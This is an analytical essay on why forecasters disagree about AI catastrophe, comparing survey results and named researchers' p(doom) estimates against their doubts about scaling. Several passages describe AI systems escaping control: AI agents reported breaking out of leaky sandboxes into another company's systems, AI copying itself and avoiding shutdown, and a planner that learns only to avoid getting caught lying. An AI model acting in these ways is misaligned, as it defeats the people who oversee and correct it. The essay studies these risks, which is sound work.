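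Ume, a concerned participant, also doubted that more computing power alone would turn existing models into superintelligence, but thought that cleverly combining existing ingredients would be enough if computing power kept growing. Ume and Gus might both have counted as doubters in a poll that asked only about scaling, even though they differed on how large the missing step was.

### Which outcomes the groups disagreed about

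The size of the gap depended heavily on the outcome and the period. The bottom four rows of this table cover a broad set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in people's well-being.

| Outcome from AI | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
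| Any of the broad set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the broad set, 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the broad set, 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of the broad set in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two groups nearly agree on the broad set of outcomes over a thousand years, but most of this convergence comes from changing the outcome rather than extending the period. For the period before 2100, replacing existential catastrophe with the broad set shrinks the gap from about 170-fold to less than fivefold. Extending the period to a thousand years then shrinks it to 1.3-fold. The skeptics may therefore have expected many bad centuries without expecting extinction in any of them, rather than the same disaster at a later date.

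The two groups' answers about how extinction might happen suggest that they disagree about what goals AI would have. The concerned group's median chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the skeptics' 0.02%. Its median chance of people using AI to cause extinction was 0.5%, about 17 times the skeptics' 0.03%.

Concerned participants thought a sufficiently advanced system would very probably develop goals that made killing people useful or acceptable. Skeptics agreed this was possible but saw no strong reason to expect it. Some thought AI would pick up human values from human data, or would have more to lose from violence than from cooperation. Many also argued that killing everyone would be very difficult. Someone who expects current methods to produce AGI soon could accept all of these arguments.

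The groups also reasoned differently about unfamiliar events. Skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this trust came from the position they were defending, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue for it, while a skeptic can point to the historical record.

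Events before 2030 explained little of the gap. The most useful question participants found was whether testers would conclude by then that AI outside the laboratory could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the answer would, on average, reduce the difference between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

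Both groups would become more worried if testers found these abilities, but the median skeptic's estimate would rise only to 1%. The groups differed more in how they would respond to a change in expert opinion. If several leading alignment researchers halved their own estimates, concerned participants would become much less worried, but most skeptics would not change their estimates.

### How much of the gap pace could explain

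LEAP's results give a rough idea of how much of the 170-fold gap could have come from different expectations about the pace of progress. If every skeptic had been certain of slow progress and every concerned participant certain of rapid progress, and pace had affected their estimates as much as it did LEAP's, pace would account for a factor of five and leave a gap of about 33-fold. It would account for 8 of the 20 percentage points that separated the groups.

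This comparison could be wrong in either direction. LEAP's question covered the deaths of more than 10% of people, while the 2023 project's covered extinction or a nearly permanent collapse. The pace of progress might matter more for the worst outcomes, because a slower disaster gives survivors time to organize. But the participants were not certain about the pace, so it probably contributed less than in the hypothetical case.

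The samples also differ. Rosenberg and colleagues chose their 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so their views were much more extreme than those of two random groups of AI researchers would be. The 170-fold gap therefore does not estimate the difference between people who doubt current methods and people who trust them. The study does show that people can be nearly certain of powerful AI this century and still give very low estimates of catastrophe.

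The skeptics' answers suggest that pace had a modest effect on their estimates. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level by 2030, the median skeptic would lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. An enforced international pause of at least six months would lower it only to 0.09%.

### Risk estimates from the same person

When different people are compared, something other than their timelines could always explain why their estimates of catastrophe differ. A cleaner method is to ask one person how likely a catastrophe would be if AGI arrived on each of several possible dates.

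For example, a forecaster who trusts scaling might put the risk at 30% if AGI arrives in 2030, 20% if it arrives in 2045 and 10% if it arrives in 2070. If they give those dates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, their overall estimate is 25%. A doubter who accepted the same three risks but gave the dates probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% would arrive at 15%. If the doubter's actual estimate is 3%, different timelines explain 10 of the 22 percentage points between them. The other 12 arise because the doubter thinks AGI is less dangerous than the first forecaster does, whatever year it arrives.

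The 2023 project came close to holding timelines fixed, because participants estimated the risk both with and without particular advances by 2030. One was an AI that, without being asked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI software. A concerned participant called Pascal put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% if this happens and 6% if it doesn't. A skeptic called Ash gave 0.12% and 0.098%.

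Both would be more worried if AI improved that quickly. But Pascal's estimate would be about 80 times Ash's if the advance happened and about 60 times if it didn't, so agreeing about this particular sign of rapid progress would barely narrow the gap between their estimates.

A few participants described the effect of timing directly. Xander, from the concerned group, said evidence of AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown would add 10 percentage points to a baseline of 35%, because AGI would seem closer. Riley, also concerned, thought the same evidence would shorten timelines but also make an adequate political response more likely, and didn't know which effect would be larger. Evidence of fast AI progress usually carries other information too, so even one person's conditional estimates don't perfectly isolate the effect of timing.

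Participants disagreed even more about what rapid economic growth would imply. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would require dangerously capable AI. Others thought it could happen only if people had learned to control AI well enough to use it everywhere, so the rapid arrival of useful AI would reassure them.

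### The missing regression

None of these sources compares people who expect the same timeline but differ in their trust in current methods. The survey of safety leaders recorded dates and estimates of catastrophe, but not trust in current methods. Field's survey measured that trust but collected neither dates nor estimates of catastrophe. In the 2023 project, doubts about current methods appear only in participants' comments, and 22 people would be too few for a reliable comparison anyway.

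AI Impacts collected HLMI dates and extinction estimates from a far larger group. No known analysis relates the two answers person by person, though one would be fairly easy to do. AI Impacts assigned different versions of its questions at random, so an analyst would have to select people who answered suitable versions of both. With 400 such people, the margin of error on the correlation would be about 0.1, compared with about 0.25 for the 59 safety leaders. The survey had no question about whether scaling is enough, so the analysis would show only how timelines relate to extinction estimates.

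To see what remains of the link with doubt, a researcher would need all three answers from the same people. A regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant, could then take this form:

ln[*E* ÷ (1 − *E*)] = *α* + *β* × *D* + *γ* × *T* + *δ* × *X* + error

Here *E* is a person's catastrophe estimate, *D* is the probability they give that scaling will not produce AGI, and *T* is their AGI date. *X* stands for other differences such as profession, country and familiarity with AI safety. The coefficient *β* measures how *E* varies with *D* when *T* and *X* are held fixed. If it is near zero, doubters and non-doubters with the same timeline give similar estimates. If it is −0.7, someone certain that scaling will fail gives about half the odds of catastrophe given by someone certain it will succeed, even though both expect AGI in the same year.

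The left side uses the logarithm of the odds because the estimates span several orders of magnitude. The skeptics in the 2023 project ended with answers from 0.0001% to 2%. On a percentage scale, those answers would look almost identical, and the people who answered 30% or 50% would dominate the result.

The most informative respondents would be doubters who expect AGI soon and people who trust scaling but expect AGI late. If a survey had almost none of either, doubt and late timelines would be so closely correlated that no regression could separate their effects.

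A single date would also be a poor measure of a timeline. Two people can both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, while one gives it a 20% chance by 2032 and the other almost none. The survey should therefore collect probabilities for several dates, and the probability that AGI never arrives.

Careless measurement could easily create a false result. If 30% of the variation in reported dates were random noise, a large survey of people with the same beliefs as the twenty hypothetical researchers near the start would give a partial correlation of about −0.22 instead of zero. Asking each person about the timeline twice, in different words, would show how much noise there was.

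The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel for AGI dates in the survey immediately before the one on catastrophe, so it should have both answers from many of the same people. It would only need to add a question about whether scaling current methods will be enough to reach AGI. With the 277 experts listed for an earlier wave, the institute would have about an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.17 or stronger. It would need about 460 people to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13.

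The same survey could ask forecasters for the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2050 by whatever method they think most likely. Their answers would then need no statistical correction for timing.

Even a clear negative *β* would not prove that doubt makes people less worried, since a general distrust of dramatic predictions could produce both the doubt and the lack of worry. Repeated surveys of the same experts could help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that they may help separate real changes of mind from noise. If forecasters came to trust scaling and then raised their catastrophe estimates without changing their AGI dates, a fixed distrust of dramatic predictions could not explain the change.

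## Named researchers who share the doubt but not the estimate

Yann LeCun and Steven Byrnes both think that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence, but that another kind of AI could do so within about ten years. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, isn't worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity. Byrnes, who studies AGI safety at the Astera Institute, reluctantly put his p(doom) at 90% in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira.

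The two researchers share the doubt and have overlapping timelines, so neither the doubt nor the timelines can explain why their estimates are so far apart. They disagree about how dangerous the next kind of AI will be.

### How much of LeCun's estimate rests on timing

According to Fortune, LeCun explained his doubt about scaling LLMs in 2025 by saying that they predict text without truly understanding the world. Brown University (2026) quoted him in April calling the industry's expectation that LLMs will reach human level "complete BS". In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) notes that any house cat can plan complex actions, and he lists what he thinks is missing: an understanding of how the world works, lasting memory, reasoning and the ability to plan at several levels of detail.

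He has been just as firm about extinction, calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He put the probability under 1% that year, and the campaign group PauseAI lists his estimate as lower than the chance of an asteroid causing extinction.

Expecting AGI to arrive late can explain little of this. According to *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's undated summary of one of his talks, he was optimistic that human-level AI could arrive in five to ten years, probably through a design other than the LLM. That is sooner than the median LEAP expert expects AGI.

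Suppose LeCun gives human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. To keep his overall estimate of extinction from AI this century under 1%, he must put the chance of extinction once such AI exists at about 1.1% or less. If he put that chance at 10%, he would have to think human-level AI less than 10% likely to arrive this century, which is hard to reconcile with expecting it in five to ten years.

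The asteroid comparison is more extreme. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, which is about a one-in-a-million chance per century. To match that figure, someone who gave human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving this century would need to put the risk from it, if it arrived, at no more than one in 10,000. LeCun probably meant the comparison loosely, but no plausible delay in AI's arrival could by itself produce a number that small.

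What LeCun says about current systems depends partly on timing. At a meeting in Seoul on October 12, 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. That limitation is a reason not to fear the AI of 2026, but it doesn't help anyone judge how dangerous a human-level system would be in 2035.

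For later systems, he offered two other reasons. He said AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no system will suddenly appear that can dominate people. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Both reasons concern how dangerous AGI would be, whatever year it arrives. In the formula used earlier, LeCun's low estimate for this century comes almost entirely from a tiny *c*2, the chance of catastrophe from AGI built by a new method.

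Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who complained that "world model" is vague, put more weight on timing than LeCun did when the two argued the skeptical side of a public debate in 2023. According to *Munk AI debate*, an online account of the event, LeCun thought his own research program could succeed where LLMs would fail. Mitchell expected both to fail, and thought AI capable of threatening humanity's existence would not arrive in the foreseeable future. *Munk AI debate* objects that everyone would still call a meteor an existential threat if astronomers found it was due to hit the Earth in 2123. The comparison is slightly unfair, because astronomers would know the meteor's path, while Mitchell doubted that anyone could yet say what dangerous AI would look like.

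### Whether AI that plans would be controllable

LeCun wants to build systems that learn a world model from video and other sensory data. Such a system would predict an abstract description of what happens next, leaving out details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. It could then plan by predicting the results of several courses of action and choosing the one that best meets its objective.

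The safety measures would be part of this process. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says systems should be "controllable and safe by design". A household robot told to clear a table might have guardrails against touching people or breaking dishes, and would discard any plan it predicted would violate them. LeCun contrasts this with LLMs, which developers make safe by fine-tuning, or further training on examples of good behavior. Fine-tuning gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get around it. A rule the system checks before every action might be harder to evade.

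But a guardrail's rule has to capture what people mean by it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also doubts that LLMs will reach AGI, accused LeCun of circular reasoning in *p(doom)*, an essay written after a US Senate hearing on AI in May 2023. LeCun had compared future AI to a brilliant assistant with no wish to dominate anyone. Marcus replied that everyone would like to build such an assistant, but that LeCun had not shown that anyone can. The guardrail design at least suggests how one might try, though it remains untested at human level because nobody has built a human-level version.

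Byrnes thinks the design would make things worse. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) starts from an AI that could found and run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field.) Random actions would never achieve such things, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones, and Byrnes sees only two workable explanations.

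Byrnes argues that LLMs get most of their ability from imitating people, which makes them fairly decent by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't ruthless. An AI could instead search for whatever actions bring about certain results, as planning programs and systems trained by trial and error do. Byrnes calls this consequentialism. Such a search will use any loophole in the objective. A powerful enough planner told that it is good for a person to be happy might drug them, and a penalty for lying could teach it only to avoid getting caught.

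Byrnes doubts that imitation can lead to superintelligence. Humans started with no textbooks and invented language, science and industry by themselves. He imagines sealing millions of today's LLMs in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new training data, and thinks they would fail to do the same. He concludes that building superintelligence will require consequentialism, either in a new kind of AI or in heavily modified LLMs. He expects a new kind, modeled on how the human brain learns.

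LeCun and Byrnes both expect this successor to learn how the world works, foresee the results of its actions and plan toward an objective. LeCun thinks engineers can write an objective and guardrails that keep it safe, but Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how, and has written separately that LeCun's proposal has an unsolved alignment problem. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, since human brains also plan and learn from reward, yet people usually aren't ruthless. He has spent years trying to work out how human social instincts prevent ruthlessness.

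The weakest part of the argument is the claim that imitation can't go far enough. A commenter asked why a system couldn't imitate how people make discoveries, along with the decency that usually accompanies it. The commenter suggested that people who could remember only the past hour might still invent things by taking careful notes, and that perhaps LLMs could too. Byrnes replied that an LLM can imitate someone before or after a month of studying a subject, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that carries over to subjects it has never seen.

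The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 count somewhat against Byrnes, because they required finding arguments that no person had written down. They don't settle the matter, because he had already told Shapira that an LLM might come up with an important new mathematical concept. He doubted that it could then spend months building further ideas on that concept while holding everything in its temporary memory.

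### Gradual or sudden

LeCun's confidence also depends on progress staying gradual. Aircraft became safe partly because each crash did limited harm, so people could learn from it and apply the lesson. The comparison with AI works only if early AI failures are also limited.

LeCun thinks recent failures fit this pattern. When Forlini asked him about incidents such as OpenAI's agents breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he replied that the agents had done what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". If so, better engineering could have prevented the break-in. But it would also mean that a leading company failed to contain a system LeCun considers far below human level. For his estimate to be right, a safe design has to exist and developers have to use it properly.

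Byrnes expects less time to learn from mistakes. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he guesses that developers could train a human-level successor on something like one consumer graphics card. He thinks reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research once the method did anything impressive. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

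If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, and governments would have little warning. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs will win support for researchers who want to replace them, many of whom sincerely describe their own approach as safer.

The human brain is Byrnes's main evidence that a much more efficient method exists, since it runs on little power and learns from far less data than an LLM. But nobody knows how the brain does this, so its existence is weak evidence that somebody will discover the method soon, and weaker evidence for his guess that 30 person-years would then be enough. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear through one sudden discovery that people could have made years earlier, though he counts nuclear chain reactions as a possible exception.

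His own timeline was "probably 5–25 years" in June 2025, which would put AGI between 2030 and 2050. In February 2026 he told Shapira that he used to say LLMs would plateau, but that this was the wrong word, because they could keep improving in some respects without ever matching people in others, as chess programs do. When pressed, he also admitted that their progress would have surprised him, but he did not lower his 90% estimate.

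Doubt about current methods affects Byrnes's estimate in two ways. It makes him less afraid of LLMs, which he thinks could not wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves. But it also stops him from being reassured when LLMs behave well. Shapira said he had become slightly less worried after using a coding agent that was highly capable and still did what he told it. Byrnes accepted that the agent was friendly but thought this didn't show how a different kind of AI would behave.

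It is less clear whether Byrnes would be much more optimistic if he trusted scaling. In 2025, his short answer to why he was so much more pessimistic than most safety researchers was that he disagreed with them about LLMs. In 2026, he argued that it hardly matters which route leads to superintelligence, because LLMs modified to reach it would become ruthless too. By that later argument, his 90% estimate depends mainly on what he thinks superintelligence requires, and only slightly on his doubt that LLMs will reach it.

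### Marcus on extinction and lesser catastrophes

Marcus is as skeptical of scaling as LeCun. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, even though companies had invested roughly half a trillion dollars in it by February 2025. But he worries much more than LeCun about what AI could do without reaching AGI.

In his essay on p(doom), he separates the chance of extinction from what he calls p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills 1% or more of the population, or about 80 million people today. For comparison, he estimates that COVID-19 killed about one person in 1,000. Extinction would require killing people everywhere on Earth, which he thinks is hard even for someone trying to do it. He finds a catastrophe much easier to imagine. For example, someone betting on a stock market crash might use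 AI to shut down the US power grid, and the United States might wrongly blame Russia and go to war.

Marcus was more worried about people giving mediocre AI too much responsibility, perhaps in running military strategy, than about a system smart enough to catch its own errors. The scenario that worried him more does not require AGI, so confidence in scaling has little bearing on how likely it is. A survey question about extinction alone would not capture most of what he fears.

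In May 2025, Gary Marcus debated Liron Shapira, who put p(doom) at about 50%. Shapira's *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* gives Marcus's estimate as below 1%. Two months later, Marcus raised his estimate to "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. He was no more confident in LLMs than before, and wrote that xAI's new model, Grok 4, was a long way from AGI.

The behavior of xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, changed Marcus's mind. Grok had praised Hitler, and the company was struggling to correct it. Musk had said he would like to be alive to see advanced AI even if it turned out badly. Marcus pictured a reckless person with political influence, a huge fleet of robots and poorly controlled software. He thought the chance of Musk having a billion robots this decade was near zero, but the possibility was enough for him to at least triple his estimate.

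Marcus revised his estimate of catastrophe while his doubt about scaling stayed the same. His new estimate is fairly close to the median of 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. LeCun's estimate is far lower than both.

Marcus returned to the subject in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people at the leading AI companies believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but doubts that they are trying to take over the world or will be soon. Even if they were, he argues, nobody has convincingly explained how superintelligence and a motive would lead to the death of every human.

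Some of this is about timing, but the last objection would apply in any year and to any method. Marcus's estimate is low largely because he thinks it would be hard to kill everyone. LeCun doesn't need that argument if he thinks the machines will be under control. Someone who agrees with Marcus about human resilience could be certain that scaling will lead to general intelligence and still give an estimate of 3%.

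The two also draw different conclusions about policy. At his Seoul appearance, LeCun opposed calls to slow AI development. Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause, but not the later one-sentence statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). In 2025 he called for serious regulation, legal liability, audits and international treaties, despite his low estimate of extinction risk.

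### Researchers who decline to give a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote in June 2024 that scaling alone had virtually no chance of leading to AGI. A month later they argued that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI well enough to guide policy.

They considered three ways to get such a number. A forecaster could look at how often similar events have happened, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no past event is similar enough. The number could come from a well-tested theory, as with the orbit of an asteroid, but there isn't one for AI. Or people could rely on the judgment of forecasters with good records. Those records come from events that happen fairly often, so they are a poor test of skill at judging very rare ones. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is one in 10,000 could go a lifetime without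 anyone noticing the error.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because organizations take a long time to adopt new tools. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than rely on forecasts of superintelligence. They are skeptical of the usual extinction scenarios but decline to give a probability, so recording their estimate as low or zero would misrepresent them.

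Some people who fear catastrophe also criticize p(doom). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its companion website includes *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which argues that a high figure can mean two things. One person may think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another that it can but won't. If everyone mistakes the second view for the first, they may give up on prevention. According to the site, even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be cause for extreme alarm.

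Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's best-known authors, are hard to class as either doubters or people who trust scaling. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding. This is a claim about what happens if somebody succeeds, so it could still be true even if LLMs fail to get there.

### Why a missing breakthrough may be little comfort

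Stuart Russell, whose chapter for AAAI warns about losing control of AI, also criticizes scaling. In March 2025 he told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him, because developers had made no comparable effort to understand what was going on inside their systems. He signed the 2023 pause letter and the later statement on extinction.

Stuart Russell's fear of AI catastrophe has never depended on LLMs. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he expected human-level AI to need several conceptual breakthroughs. He proposed making such machines uncertain about what people want, so that they would have a reason to accept correction and let people switch them off. Like LeCun, he thinks a different design could be controllable, but he doesn't assume that the people who invent the next method will choose a safe design.

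Russell often tells the story of Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A field may therefore be one idea away from a dangerous technology while its leading experts see no route to it. This is only one case, though, and many predicted breakthroughs never came.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, disputes the inference from "LLMs can't be AGI" to "AGI is too far away to worry about". According to the post, the timing depends on how different the next method would have to be from current ones. The transformer, the design behind LLMs, dates from 2017. Training chatbots on human feedback followed in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering followed in 2024. If the next method is about as big an advance as either of the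 last two, finding it might take only a few years. It could take much longer if the advance needed is as big as the invention of neural networks in the 1950s.

The dates make the case for a quick arrival look slightly stronger than it is, because recent steps seem larger to people who lived through them. Still, a doubter who relies on delay has to explain why the missing piece is large. Byrnes thinks it is large but could still come soon.

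Even a firm doubter may leave some room for LLMs to cause a catastrophe. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, was surer than ever in September 2025 that LLMs would not scale to AGI. In a comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025), Ruthenis still gave about a 20% chance to a group of outcomes in which LLMs transform the world, lead to runaway progress or kill everyone. The 20% includes good outcomes, so it isn't an estimate of catastrophe alone.

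### People who trust current methods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects a great deal from current methods and also sees serious danger. He predicts "a country of geniuses in a data center", which Shapira summarized in February 2026 as perhaps two years away and probably less than five. Byrnes disagreed because he doesn't think LLMs can get there. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That phrase could include outcomes well short of extinction.

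In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He must therefore think extremely capable AI has at least a 10% chance of arriving in that time. His estimate doesn't show whether he thinks scaling will be enough to produce it, because he might expect human or AI researchers to find new methods.

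Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are the usual examples of people who accept the current approach but still give a low estimate. In *AI Is Easy to Control*, from late 2023, they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers can see and adjust every parameter of a neural network, which gives them far more influence over it than parents have over a child. They also thought AI would learn human values early in training, because so much human writing expresses them.

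Seeing every parameter isn't enough to understand what each one does, and an AI can know what people value without caring about it. But the essay does show how trust in current methods can *lower* an estimate. If imitating people makes LLMs relatively safe, then building AGI from LLMs is good news. Byrnes accepts that imitation makes today's LLMs relatively safe.

Belrose and Pope were writing about AI trained in broadly the current way. They weren't forecasting that scaling would be enough for AGI, so they are an imperfect match for this combination. Their 1% estimate is also three years old and predates the wide use of AI agents, so it is a weak guide to what either of them thinks now.

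A possible second case is Benjamin Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic. Sizzltek, a copy of Wikipedia's article on p(doom), lists his estimate as 0–10%, which is only loosely low because the top of the range is above the median AI author's 5%. Anthropic depends heavily on LLMs, which suggests that Mann trusts them, though he could sell the technology without thinking it will become AGI.

### The four combinations

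The table sorts the clearest cases by whether the researcher expects current methods to reach AGI and how dangerous they think AI will be. "Low" means 3% or less.

| View of current methods | Person | When powerful AI might come | Stated danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts them, low estimate | LeCun | 5–10 years, by another design (undated) | Not worried "at all" about extinction (October 2026) |
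| Doubts them, low estimate | Marcus | Eventually, but not soon (September 2026) | "Maybe 3%" for extinction (July 2025) |
| Doubts them, sees grave danger | Byrnes | Probably 5–25 years (June 2025) | 90% for doom (February 2026) |
| Doubts them, sees grave danger | Russell | After several breakthroughs (2019) | Warns of losing control, no figure in the AAAI chapter (2025) |
| Trusts them, sees grave danger | Amodei | Probably under 5 years (February 2026) | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (2025) |
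| Accepts them, low estimate | Belrose and Pope | No date | About 1% for a takeover (2023) |

Byrnes's position shows that doubting current methods doesn't logically require a low estimate of catastrophe. He thinks that LLMs will fall short, that somebody will find another method, and that this method will probably be disastrous. These claims are consistent, whether or not they are right. LeCun accepts the first two but rejects the third, and doubt about current methods doesn't settle which of them is right.

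The doubt could still lower estimates on average. A few doubters with estimates of 90% wouldn't rule out a strong tendency for doubters to worry less. The table can't show the size of any such tendency, because the numbers in its last column measure different things. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts such figures by whether people think outside controls on AI will be enough. That question would separate LeCun from Byrnes better than one about scaling.

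Interests and surroundings may also have shaped these views. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to LLMs, so he has a financial reason to think LLMs are a dead end and the alternative is safe. Amodei runs a company that sells LLMs. People with similar technical knowledge also reach different estimates. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, and both are deeply concerned about AI's risks. Axios gives Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction as 10–20%.

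The number of people in each row doesn't show how common each combination is. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence, which would make his view rare in his field. Journalists and podcasters also have good reasons to seek out people with striking opinions, so a researcher who doubts scaling and puts the risk at 4% is unlikely to get much coverage.

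## Whether estimates moved as AI systems improved

If doubt about current methods keeps catastrophe estimates low, people who stop doubting should raise their estimates. The progress of 2025 and 2026 gave many doubters a reason to reconsider, but no known survey has answers from the same people to the same catastrophe question in both years. The closest evidence comes from LEAP's forecasters, whose predictions of AI's overall impact on society rose slightly when they were asked again nine months later.

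### Following the same people

Differences between people, such as profession, country and temperament, mostly stay the same when one person answers a survey twice, so they can't explain why that person's answers changed. The regression described earlier related a person's catastrophe estimate (*E*) to their doubt (*D*), AGI date (*T*) and other characteristics (*X*). Subtract each person's first answers from their second, and it becomes

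change in ln[*E* ÷ (1 − *E*)] = *k* + *β* × (change in *D*) + *γ* × (change in *T*) + error

*X* drops out if it hasn't changed. The new term, *k*, is the shift that everyone shares. News of a serious AI accident, for example, could raise estimates both among people who lost their doubt and among those who kept it. Suppose that people who lost their doubt raised their estimates by 3 percentage points and people who kept it raised theirs by 2. Losing the doubt could then account for only 1 point of the first group's rise.

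Some influences would still make it look as though one belief had changed the other. For example, a skeptic who takes a job at an AI company might come to trust its methods and, separately, raise their estimate of catastrophe after hearing more about the dangers from new colleagues.

The more surprising progress is, the more it should change a belief. Imagine a doubter who gives current methods a 20% chance of being enough for AGI. They think a certain breakthrough has a 30% chance of happening within a year if current methods are enough, and a 5% chance if they are not. If it happens, they should raise their 20% to 60% by Bayes' rule. With the invented numbers used earlier for two equally dangerous kinds of AGI, their estimate of a catastrophe by 2035 rises from 1.8% to 4.4%, but their estimate for 2100 rises only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

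Doubters should hardly change their estimates in response to progress they expected. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later made about equally accurate forecasts. Someone who thinks test scores are a poor measure of progress toward HLMI can predict rapid gains on tests and still expect HLMI late.

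### A Millennium Prize problem

One doubt that clearly became outdated was about mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%, according to Murphy and colleagues.

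Forecasters who gave low estimates often argued that LLMs were the wrong kind of system. Several said success would take entirely new architectures, such as neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. Another thought that pattern matching would not extend to the creativity these problems require.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can find a proof's central idea by itself, which many forecasters with low estimates of AI catastrophe had doubted.

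Some forecasts were low because of the prize rules rather than doubt about the technology. The rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and receiving the award. Many low forecasters thought this nearly ruled out 2027 and 2030 whatever AI could do, so the 2040 answers are a better guide to what they thought AI could achieve. The median expert already thought success by 2040 was more likely than not, so the proof came early but didn't contradict that forecast.

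### Longer software tasks

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

The experts seem to have expected a sharp slowdown. Their median forecast for 2026, a rise in the record from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 by the end of the year, means one doubling about every seven months. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight in 2030 would then take one doubling roughly every three years. (The two medians may come from different people.)

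METR's later measurements show no such slowdown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. But both figures are for 50% success, and a model can succeed half the time on much longer tasks than it can complete 80% of the time, so they don't show that the eight-hour forecast has come true.

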